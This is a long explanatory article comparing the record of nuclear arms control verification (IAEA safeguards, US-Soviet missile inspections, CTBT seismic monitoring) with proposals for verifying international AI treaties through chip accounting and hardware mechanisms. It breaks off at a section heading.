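# What nuclear arms control verification suggests about AI-enforced treaties between rivals

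## How were nuclear treaties verified, and how often did verification fail?

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement. It does not include punishing violations. Rival states have verified nuclear agreements for more than fifty years, with satellites, inspectors and seismic sensors. People who want international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) often look to that experience for guidance.

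AI treaties, AI-based verification and AI-enforced treaties are easy to confuse. An AI treaty is an agreement between states that limits how they develop or use AI, for example by requiring outside approval for very large training runs. In AI-based verification, an AI system collects, analyses or judges the evidence for a treaty on any subject, such as missiles. In an AI-enforced treaty, AI systems carry out the terms or refuse to break them, so that compliance depends less on what people later choose to do. A state could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

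In the main study comparing nuclear and AI treaties, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed three families of nuclear agreement and argued that, with enough preparation, states could make AI treaties about as manageable to verify as nuclear ones. How reassuring this is depends on how well nuclear verification worked.

### Safeguards on nuclear material

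The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognised five nuclear-weapon states and committed every other member never to build the bomb. Those other members must accept safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency concentrates on uranium and plutonium because, as Baker explains, getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a weapon. Both metals are also unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and give off radiation. But civilian nuclear technology can also be used to produce material for weapons. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can be rearranged to enrich it for a bomb, and reactors produce plutonium as a by-product.

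Under safeguards, a government first declares its facilities that hold nuclear material, with a few exceptions such as mines, and requires operators to keep accounts of what they hold, receive and ship. It also provides floor plans, which inspectors check against the building during and after construction. The inspectors then compare the accounts with the material itself, largely by counting items, tipping cans to feel their weight, taking radiation readings and sending samples to a laboratory. They measure a random sample closely because they can't measure everything. Between visits, the agency relies on tamper-indicating seals and its own cameras. If the seals are intact and the footage shows that nobody touched the stored material, inspectors can still rely on the last count.

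The IAEA decides how intensively to inspect using two estimates. The first is the "significant quantity", the amount of material it thinks a state would need for one weapon, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that matters for a bomb) in highly enriched uranium. The second is the time a state would need to turn missing material into a finished weapon. Inspectors return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to notice a loss before that time is up. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion and accepts the remaining risk because each further measurement adds less.

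Critics dispute both estimates. Some think a weapon could need only an eighth to a half of the official quantity, and modern centrifuges enrich uranium faster than the inspection timetable assumes. If they are right about the quantity, inspectors with a 90% chance of noticing 8 kg of missing plutonium have a lower chance of noticing the loss of just enough for one bomb.

When the figures do not match, the IAEA asks for an explanation, repeats the count or requests wider access. In principle, it can report a state to the UN Security Council if it cannot verify compliance, without proving that anyone stole anything. In practice, the agency keeps such reports for serious cases, and governments decide what to do next.

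All of this applies only to places the state has declared. The standard NPT agreements, called comprehensive safeguards agreements, gave inspectors few ways to find undeclared sites. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 showed how serious this gap was. Iraq had used undeclared facilities while inspectors were visiting its declared ones, and it came close to building a bomb.

To fix this, the IAEA's board approved a model text in 1997 for an optional agreement called the Additional Protocol. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a history whose co-authors include the model text's principal drafter, describes the protocol's purpose as giving a fuller picture of everything nuclear that a state does. A state that signs one must report on such things as mines, centrifuge workshops and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors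 can visit those places at 24 hours' notice and can, with some qualifications, ask to go anywhere else. They can also wipe a surface with a cloth and test the cloth for uranium particles that should not be there.

Inspectors still need someone to tell them where to look. Baker found that the IAEA learns of suspect sites mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence services and has no comprehensive method of its own for finding them. Many states have also never signed an Additional Protocol. For those states, the IAEA does not report that secret facilities are absent, because it cannot know whether they are.

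### Counting missiles

The first American-Soviet missile limits, in 1972, involved no inspectors, because Moscow refused them. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, introduced inspectors. START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, also used them to verify cuts in long-range weapons.

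These three treaties worked in much the same way. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and (where the treaty covered them) bombers, with locations and dimensions, and updated the list as it moved or destroyed them. Mayhew and colleagues call this the lifecycle principle, since each weapon stays in the accounts from its first entry until its elimination. Each side could then make a fixed number of visits a year to the declared sites, many at short notice, to compare the list with what was there. Annual quotas ranged from 10 to 28 across the treaties. New START's was 18, according to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

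A detailed list is risky to falsify. If Russia had declared only a national total, the United States would have needed to know about a large share of Russian bases to expose a lie. Because Russia declared a figure for every base, a visit to a single base could expose one.

START I still used satellites for verification. Either side could request a "display in the open", and the host then had to open the roofs of its missile shelters and leave the mobile launchers in view. *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification* (Glaser, 2024) reproduces an image of one such display in Russia in 2005.

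Warheads were harder to count, because one missile can carry several and their shape is secret. START I avoided the problem by attributing a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many it carried. New START was the first treaty to let inspectors count warheads directly, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* notes. The host put pliable covers over the re-entry vehicles, the casings that bring warheads back through the atmosphere, so that the inspector could count them without seeing their design. Stored warheads stayed outside the limits, on the reasoning that they cannot be used in a surprise first strike.

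The most intrusive arrangement was monitoring at the factory gate. Under INF and START I, teams of 30 monitors lived beside three missile plants in the other country and watched every exit around the clock, without going inside. At Votkinsk in Russia, the Americans used an industrial X-ray machine to confirm that the missiles coming out were the permitted single-warhead SS-25. New START's negotiators dropped gate monitoring, reportedly because it cost a lot and added little.

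By Glaser's count, the two sides carried out about 850 inspections under INF and more than 1,100 under START I. They watched each other destroy almost 2,700 missiles under INF.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its International Monitoring System uses four kinds of sensor. Seismic stations detect vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations detect the radioactive traces that an explosion can release. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities by February 2026.

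Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how seismic data become a located event. At each station, software compares the signal's strength over a short window with its strength over a long one, and records an arrival when the ratio passes a set level. Because a source is hard to locate from one arrival, a second program searches for a single place and time that would explain the arrivals at several stations. Human analysts then review the candidate events. Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors whose combined signal stands out better from the noise. The gain grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so 16 sensors improve the signal-to-noise ratio at most fourfold. For airborne particles, analysts run a wind model backwards from the station that caught them to estimate where they came from.

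Analysts also have to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward on all sides and makes strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. An earthquake, in which rock slips past rock, makes relatively strong shear waves, which move the ground sideways. Analysts compare the two kinds of wave, and they also compare the whole recording with older ones from the same area. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waveforms of a magnitude 4.8 event close to China's Lop Nur test site looked more like those of past earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests. Much smaller events are harder to identify because few stations record them well.

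If it is unclear whether an event was a nuclear test, the treaty allows inspectors to visit the site, take measurements and drill for samples, provided 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's executive council agree. But they can do so only once the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of those have not ratified, including the United States and China, and ratifications by other states cannot replace theirs. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (Kommersant, 2026) reports that a 179th state ratified in 2026, but the treaty remains out of force.

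### What the systems caught and what they missed

Baker concluded that the strongest widely used verification system in each family had "zero known major failures". The three systems are safeguards with an Additional Protocol, the inspections under INF, START I and New START, and the International Monitoring System.

The older safeguards did much worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under comprehensive agreements without the IAEA noticing. The agency also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and weapons-related purchases by South Korea. It did conclude that a building in Syria had "very likely" been a reactor, but only several years after Israel bombed it. The accounting worked at declared sites, but states that wanted a bomb evaded it by working in secret. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under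 these safeguards, and the first inspections in North Korea revealed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

Baker's count of zero excludes these cases because they happened under a weaker system. That is accurate, but it makes the stronger system look slightly better than it should. Governments strengthened safeguards because of Iraq, so counting only the cases since then leaves out the failure that led to the change.

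That record also contains few tests. Baker knows of one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme while under an Additional Protocol. Inspectors took samples at three suspect sites there, at least some of which other states had pointed out, and found particles of processed uranium at all three. That counts as a detection, although it is unclear how late it came. Evaluations elsewhere are slow. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement were free of undeclared activity.

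The missile inspections also never faced a severe test. Neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have attempted the worst breach, keeping far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. The one allegation of serious secret cheating came 26 years after INF took effect, when the United States accused Russia of having developed and flight-tested a banned missile. Baker tentatively counts this as a verification success, mainly for satellites and other national means. The INF inspections had ended in 2001. The treaty's joint commission could not resolve each side's accusations, and INF collapsed in 2019.

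The monitoring system detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, which is its best result. The first, in 2006, registered at about magnitude 4.1. The system can detect much smaller events near a known test site. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) reports more than 20 small aftershocks there in 2021, nearly all below magnitude 3 and visible to only two stations. These detections show how sensitive the network is, but North Korea announced its tests, so it remains unclear how well the network would detect a test that a state was trying to hide.

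Catching every attempt to cheat is weak evidence that verification works when there were so few attempts. A system that caught only half of all cheats would still catch two out of two a quarter of the time. Cheating may have been rare because states expected to be caught, and Baker takes the lack of attempts as some evidence of this. But states sometimes had other reasons to comply. When the United States and Russia agreed on further cuts in 2002, in a treaty with no verification of its own, American intelligence expected Russia to comply because its arsenal was expensive to maintain.

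Some cheating may also have gone undiscovered. Baker responds that a state which builds nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige wants others to know about them, and that new governments often reveal what old ones concealed. This is persuasive for a finished arsenal, although Israel and South Africa are partial exceptions. It is much less persuasive for the violations now in dispute, such as a few extra warheads on permitted missiles or a very small test, because a state would want to keep those secret permanently.

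### The end of New START and the disputed tests

The United States and Russia agreed to stop inspecting each other's bases during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to a fact sheet from NTI, an American security nonprofit, the United States tried to restart inspections in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 President Putin suspended New START, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the treaty's central limits but stopped carrying out its verification provisions.

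Without inspections, compliance with New START's warhead limit became uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the limit on deployed warheads by a small number during parts of 2024. Inspectors had counted the warheads on missiles, and without those counts nobody could make a firmer assessment. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no American answer. By October, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026), the Trump administration was pushing for mutual visits to nuclear sites with China, which New START had never covered.

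One side stopped letting inspectors in, and no system that depends on the host's consent has a technical remedy for that. A count of missed violations would not include this, because the inspectors did not overlook anything.

The day after the treaty lapsed, the American undersecretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that China allegedly used decoupling, setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reached the surrounding rock as seismic waves. The Chinese foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless".

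On 6 February the CTBTO (2026) stated that its sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. It added that they can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. On 17 February a second American official gave a time, 9:18 GMT, and a magnitude, 2.75. The same day, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level and too weak for anyone to judge their cause from these data alone.

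A real test might have looked like that if it was decoupled. According to a 2012 National Academies of Sciences report that Liang cites, the best decoupling on record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In hard rock like that at Lop Nur, the factor would be 20 to 40, so a 300-tonne explosion there could look like one of roughly 8 to 15 tonnes, well under the network's general threshold. Hiding it would still be risky, because near a known test site analysts can match new signals against recordings of old explosions. Two researchers at a centre in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated in 2020 that this may reveal blasts of a few tons or less.

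More sensitive methods, though, detect many more small events, and somebody has to explain each of them. Kitov reprocessed three days of the network's data from the wider region, using recordings of past events as templates, and found 30 candidate events where the official bulletin listed one. Their timing suggests that most came from open-pit mines and other industry.

The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. It found strong compressional waves in the signal, which would fit an explosion, but warned that natural earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test, though a state that used decoupling to hide a test would presumably hide the surface work too.

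Both governments claimed more than this evidence supports. An American official spoke of a "probable explosion" and, Newsday reported, complained that China had refused seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which the country's ambassador in Vienna cited the CTBTO's first statement as a refutation. But the CTBTO's network is reliable only for explosions of 500 tonnes or more, so its data cannot refute a claim about a much smaller one.

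Washington has made similar accusations against Russia. As of October 2026, nobody had independently confirmed either set of accusations, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and President Trump had threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". On 30 September, American scientists set off conventional explosives underground to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear blasts. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a decoupled nuclear blast.

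How much a missed test matters depends on its size. The National Academies thought that explosions under 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield designs, but that improving implosion weapons would require larger ones. Mayhew and colleagues say that verification aims for "sufficient confidence", not certainty, which usually means catching violations big enough to matter. The test ban fits this standard poorly because it prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those too small for sensors to detect. The treaty's drafters left those cases to on-site inspectors. Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) reported that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing such an inspection in Namibia in November 2026. Inspectors have no right to carry one out at Lop Nur until the treaty enters into force.

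## Can nuclear methods be carried over to AI chips and data centres?

Baker used the nuclear record to judge one narrow kind of AI treaty, which would set rules for training runs so large that they need thousands of specialised chips. Such a rule might require a developer to stop training a model once its skill at cyberattacks reached an agreed level. Baker considered hardware-based verification, in which mechanisms built into the chips, such as a tamper-evident log, record what the chips did. The idea came from a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which focuses on chips because inspectors can count them, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to track.

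### Three obstacles and their nuclear precedents

Baker reviewed the objections that states had raised in nuclear negotiations and identified three that seemed likely to be obstacles for AI: secrecy and security, direct cost, and missing legal precedent. Baker counted an obstacle as "manageable" if states had adopted at least one nuclear verification system that faced an equally hard or harder one, and had found that the system worked.

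Secrecy is a harder problem for checking AI training than it was for inspecting centrifuge plants and missile bases. States agreed to reveal where those sites were and let inspectors near them, and chip owners would have to do the same for data centres. But the nuclear inspectors never had to examine the secret itself. To check a training run, somebody or something has to examine the code, the data or the finished model, which are what the owner wants to protect. The preparation Baker calls for is therefore demanding, because it requires ways of checking chips that protect the information on them and open no new route for sabotage. Nuclear arms control offers no model for this, as Baker's appendix on the analogy acknowledges.

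The costs come from building the mechanisms into chips, inspecting the chips to confirm that the mechanisms are intact, and running the mechanisms. The IAEA's nuclear inspections are a precedent only for the cost of inspection. For the other two costs, Baker relies on future research to make the mechanisms cheap enough, and on rules that apply only to the largest projects.

The legal obstacle has the clearest history. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors, spread during the 1960s to all of a state's declared facilities, and reached undeclared ones only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. American-Soviet missile inspections also grew treaty by treaty. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI whose powers can grow. The legal route for expanding those powers matters, because the IAEA could adopt new inspection technology by majority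 vote, but wider inspection rights needed ratification by each state, which took years longer and remains incomplete.

That gradual approach took about three decades, which may be too slow for AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat a warning from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that the technology could advance while diplomats are still negotiating.

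Baker concludes that AI treaties could be about as manageable as nuclear ones if these preparations are made, and that the problems would be worse without them. Baker does not address whether states want a treaty, whether they should want one, or what else could make negotiations fail. The test for "manageable" is also generous, because it requires only a separate precedent for each obstacle. An AI treaty might have to overcome all three obstacles at once, and states that accepted one burden in the past might not accept the combination.

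Nuclear and AI verification have a lot in common. Permitted and forbidden work use the same equipment, the sites hold secrets, companies as well as governments have to submit to checks, and a cheating state might put great effort into hiding its violations. Chips are easier to control in one way, since a handful of firms make the most advanced ones, while uranium sources and nuclear plants are more spread out. The largest political difference when Baker was writing in 2023 was that nuclear weapons had already proved dangerous, while some of the risks from AI were still speculative. Governments were therefore likely to tolerate less cost and intrusion for an AI treaty. Baker left open whether inspections would stay affordable given the amount of equipment, and whether inspectors could judge compliance without seeing valuable trade secrets.

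### Keeping count of the chips

Baker sketched an accounting scheme to show that inspectors could at least keep track of the hardware, but did not recommend that anyone adopt it. States would declare every cutting-edge AI chip, with its location and a unique ID number, and the machines that make such chips. They would keep data-centre chips only in declared factories, data centres, storage sites and scrapping sites, or in transit between them.

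Most of the checks come from nuclear practice. At a chip factory, instruments on the machines record output, and monitors at the gates look for unreported shipments, as they once did at missile plants. Inspectors compare the factory's purchases of materials with its declared output, and satellites look for secret factories. At a data centre, inspectors pick identifying numbers at random from the declared list and ask to see those chips. They also look for chips that are not on the list, compare the building with its floor plan to find hidden rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody can move chips out during the visit. Inspectors also watch when an operator scraps old chips. Baker counted at least five layers of defence against hidden stocks of chips and three against tampering.

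The scheme works best for chips made after it begins. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites reports that smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced NVIDIA chips into China. A state that holds smuggled chips could leave them out of its first declaration.

Inspectors would not need to look at every declared chip. A standard approximation gives the number they have to check:

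n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items on the list, d is the number that are missing or false, and b is the chance inspectors will accept of missing all d of them. Suppose a store lists 1,000 cans of plutonium and 8 are fakes. If the inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all eight, b is 0.1. The eighth root of 0.1 is about 0.75, so they have to check a quarter of the cans, or 250. If a data centre lists 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing, the thousandth root of 0.1 is about 0.9977, so the inspectors have to check only about 230 chips.

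The list of chips is a hundred times longer than the list of cans, but the sample is slightly smaller. Sample size depends mainly on the share of items missing, which is 0.8% for the cans and 1% for the chips. Smaller diversions therefore require larger samples. If only 100 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 2,300.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose at random and can recognise a false item. Inspectors also sample only from the declared list, so however many chips they check, they learn nothing about undeclared chips or about what any chip computed.

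Baker used a similar formula to compare the burden of chip inspections with that of the IAEA's inspections. The agency carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and estimates at the time put the number of large data centres at between 100 and 1,000, so the number of visits looked manageable. To estimate how many chips inspectors would need to check, Baker assumed 2.5 billion usable chips, far more than existed, and a violation that needed 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. A 90% chance of detecting it would take between 58,000 and 580,000 chip checks a year. The IAEA checked very roughly 165,000 items a year, counting 25,000 seals and an assumed 140,000 other items. Baker also estimated that if each check put 100 chips out of use for a day, the lost production would be 0.006% of world output, even if AI chips produced all of that output, compared with 0.002% for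 nuclear inspections.

Baker stressed that these figures are rough estimates. They cover only the inspections, not the cost of redesigning or replacing chips. They assume that consumer chips can't be used to get around the rules and that inspectors can measure a factory's output without stopping it. They also depend on how many chips a violation needs. If better methods cut that number from 10,000 to 1,000, inspectors would need about ten times as many checks for the same chance of detection.

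### What a chip does not reveal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) says that governments would need to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do. Nuclear accounting is a good model for locating the chips but a poor one for the other two tasks.

Nuclear methods are hard to carry over to AI chips because a chip looks the same after permitted work as after forbidden work. Nuclear material, by contrast, carries physical evidence of what people have done to it. Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, and enrichment leaves telltale particles behind. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked alike from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads, and other trained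 experts could check such a measurement against an objective standard. No comparable test shows in advance that an AI model will cause harm, and research into how models work internally does not yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept.

Watching from a distance doesn't help much either. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that satellites can show roughly how large a data centre is, but its chips can run almost any computation. It concludes that states could not verify rules on AI development with satellites and spies alone. The missile limits of 1972 did rely on such methods, but a missile silo has far fewer possible uses than a data centre.

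A guest commentary in AI Frontiers rejects the nuclear comparison altogether. It argues that AI has no input like enriched uranium that suppliers can withhold, that today's leading chipmakers will eventually lose their advantage, and that anyone can copy a trained model because it is software. These are strong objections to a plan for keeping AI out of other countries' hands. They are weaker against a treaty between rivals that already have advanced chips, because each side would only need to see what the other was doing. The objection about copying still applies, though, because a state could account for every chip and not know who held a copy of a dangerous model.

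### Compute as a measure of capability

Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. Experts dispute how much plutonium a bomb needs, but that amount doesn't fall year after year. Developers may also be able to split training between many small sites, none of which looks large enough to regulate. Newer "reasoning" models do better when they compute for longer before answering, so a limit on training alone misses part of their ability.

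Baker, Kulp and colleagues concede much of this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They think states probably cannot prevent violations at any fixed level of compute indefinitely. Verification would instead cover the most advanced AI of the day, so that governments could understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities became cheap. If governments needed longer, they could limit chip production or compute-heavy experiments with new algorithms, though this would be costly.

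That is a more modest aim than the IAEA's. Its safeguards are meant to help permanently stop nuclear weapons from spreading, whereas AI verification under this plan would gain time. The growing size of the largest AI projects helps the plan. By early 2025 they were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, and a project that large is hard to hide, even as older abilities get cheaper to reproduce. The plan covers both training and using models, provided the work occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Smaller-scale use of a powerful model would escape most of the checks, and Baker and colleagues accept that it might still be dangerous.

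Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. Even under these assumptions, they judge that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, though not today. They argue that inspectors could catch a large project split into a thousand small jobs by testing only a random selection of small jobs. Consumer graphics cards are a harder problem because the best are nearly as capable as AI chips. A treaty might have to cover those cards as well or limit what they can do. Harack and colleagues expect only limited success in verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after five years.

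### Which tools exist

Baker's 2023 argument relied mainly on mechanisms inside the chip. Two years later, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification and argued that each could in principle verify compliance by itself if states fully implemented it.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the code and data they run | Basic features are on sale; a limited signing tool exists |
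| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Proposal; the strongest version needs new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate how much computing took place, and trusted chips rerun parts of the declared work | Researchers have tested ways to rerun work; the full system is a proposal |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
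| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepts and hacking | In use already; reliability unclear |

Two security features already on sale would be especially useful. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties put encrypted data into a program that both have examined, and gives them only the result. NVIDIA, Huawei, Google and others have released or announced versions of it. The UK AI Security Institute has used these features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The pilot is a real prototype, but its participants were cooperating. In a treaty between rivals, the government under inspection might control the building, the operators and even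 the chip's manufacturer.

Baker and colleagues doubt that today's features would survive this. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after they have made the chip, and replacing 4 million leading AI chips at 2023 prices would cost about $120 billion. Harack and colleagues say that inspectors cannot examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, and they expect any new on-chip mechanism to take several years to spread.

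Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides can help design and inspect them. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy some in as little as several months, which seems optimistic for a complete system. Baker and colleagues warn that precise verification might require a sensor or tap for every chip, or millions of devices. Tapping all the traffic between chips would also require modifying proprietary equipment, they add. Sensors are also imprecise. If power readings had a 5% margin of error, a site with 100,000 chips could conceal the work of 5,000, enough for a large project by Baker and colleagues' definition. They accept that these tools best suit the early years of a treaty, while a small amount of undeclared computing is still tolerable.

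Harack and colleagues describe how these methods could be combined. While a job runs, the chips or the network equipment produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string that is tied to the exact code and data but doesn't reveal them. Later, the state under inspection brings the code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard. Computers there check them against the string and run the other side's tests on them, and only the results leave the building. Like the pliable covers used on warheads, this would allow inspection while keeping sensitive details hidden. The method fails if some jobs run without producing a string, so inspectors would also have to examine the equipment and keep watching it. The neutral data centre is still a proposal, and the report lists even a roadmap for building one as future research.

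The two studies differ most on confidential computing. Harack and colleagues think it might be rolled out quickly because leading chips already have it, while Baker and colleagues expect attackers to break the current versions. Baker and colleagues' view is safer to plan on, because the Oxford report's pessimistic assumptions cover AI progress and politics but do not include a determined state defeating the chips' security. The report treats that possibility as a question for further research.

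Methods that rely on people need much less invention. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper credited 287 contributors, and a secret project of that size would depend on all of them keeping quiet. But a government could choose a small, loyal team, so Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on these methods alone. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

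Baker and colleagues reported that most of the technical problems were getting little or no research as of early 2025. One leading design for devices attached to chips had received $4.1 million in grants the year before. In 2026, Fujimoto and Benz still considered technical verification unprepared for military AI. States could begin to register and count chips with methods they already have, but Baker's 2023 conclusion depends on secure, privacy-preserving checks that are still only pilots and proposals.

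## Would rival states accept the intrusion?

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused to let American inspectors near its missiles, but in the 1987 INF Treaty it agreed to let them live beside a missile plant. That change is the best evidence of what makes a rival accept intrusive inspections.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and asked to inspect both missile bases and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and pads for both. Moscow rejected the inspections, and the talks failed. Washington had stopped asking for inspections by the time of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which led to the 1972 limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit better satellites, which let each side check on the other without its permission. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, also credit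 changes in the rockets. Missiles had moved into hardened silos by then, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, so American analysts could easily tell them apart.

INF dealt with smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and escape the satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to a single production plant and devised a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. They knew that Moscow could still hide some violations.

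Soviet leaders changed their minds too. According to Coe and Vaynman, memoirs and Politburo accounts show that they came to see the military's objections mostly as a way to hide waste and incompetence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues more broadly that political change at home creates uncertainty, and that states that had expected to be deceived may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 would fit that pattern. The two accounts are compatible, since Washington was asking for less and the new Soviet leadership was more willing to agree.

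### The transparency-security tradeoff

Coe and Vaynman's general theory starts from two states, one of which could secretly build weapons while the other watches and can respond by arming or going to war. Both would be better off agreeing that the first state will not arm. For the agreement to last, monitoring has to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out a small discount for delay, that requires:

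[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes the effort if it has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheat gains by being armed instead of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected net gain from cheating.

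In an invented example where S is 5, G is 20, k is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, monitoring must have at least a 22% chance of exposing the effort in each period. If the effort becomes twice as likely to succeed, the required chance rises to 62.5%. A technology that lets a cheat pull ahead quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

The theory also sets an upper limit on monitoring. Inspectors who look for banned weapons may learn other things, such as how to attack the base they are visiting. If they would learn too much, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement, so the inspected state will refuse to let them in. A deal is possible only if some level of transparency is enough to deter cheating but still leaves the inspected state secure. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model,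 however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq in the 1990s is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted access to that office and to his palaces. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the tradeoff between transparency and security. No one can prove that counterfactual, but Iraq does seem to have resisted inspection even when it had no weapons to hide.

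States may also resist inspection to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks were dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop believing British promises of protection if the French found out. Treaties on large warships succeeded because spies and newspapers could follow battleship construction without inspectors. A government that was short of AI chips, or whose data centres kept breaking down, might keep inspectors out for the same reason Britain did.

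One remedy is a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust that inspector to report cheating and keep everything else secret. The reported American infiltration of UN inspection teams in Iraq is a bad precedent.

### Where AI data centres fall

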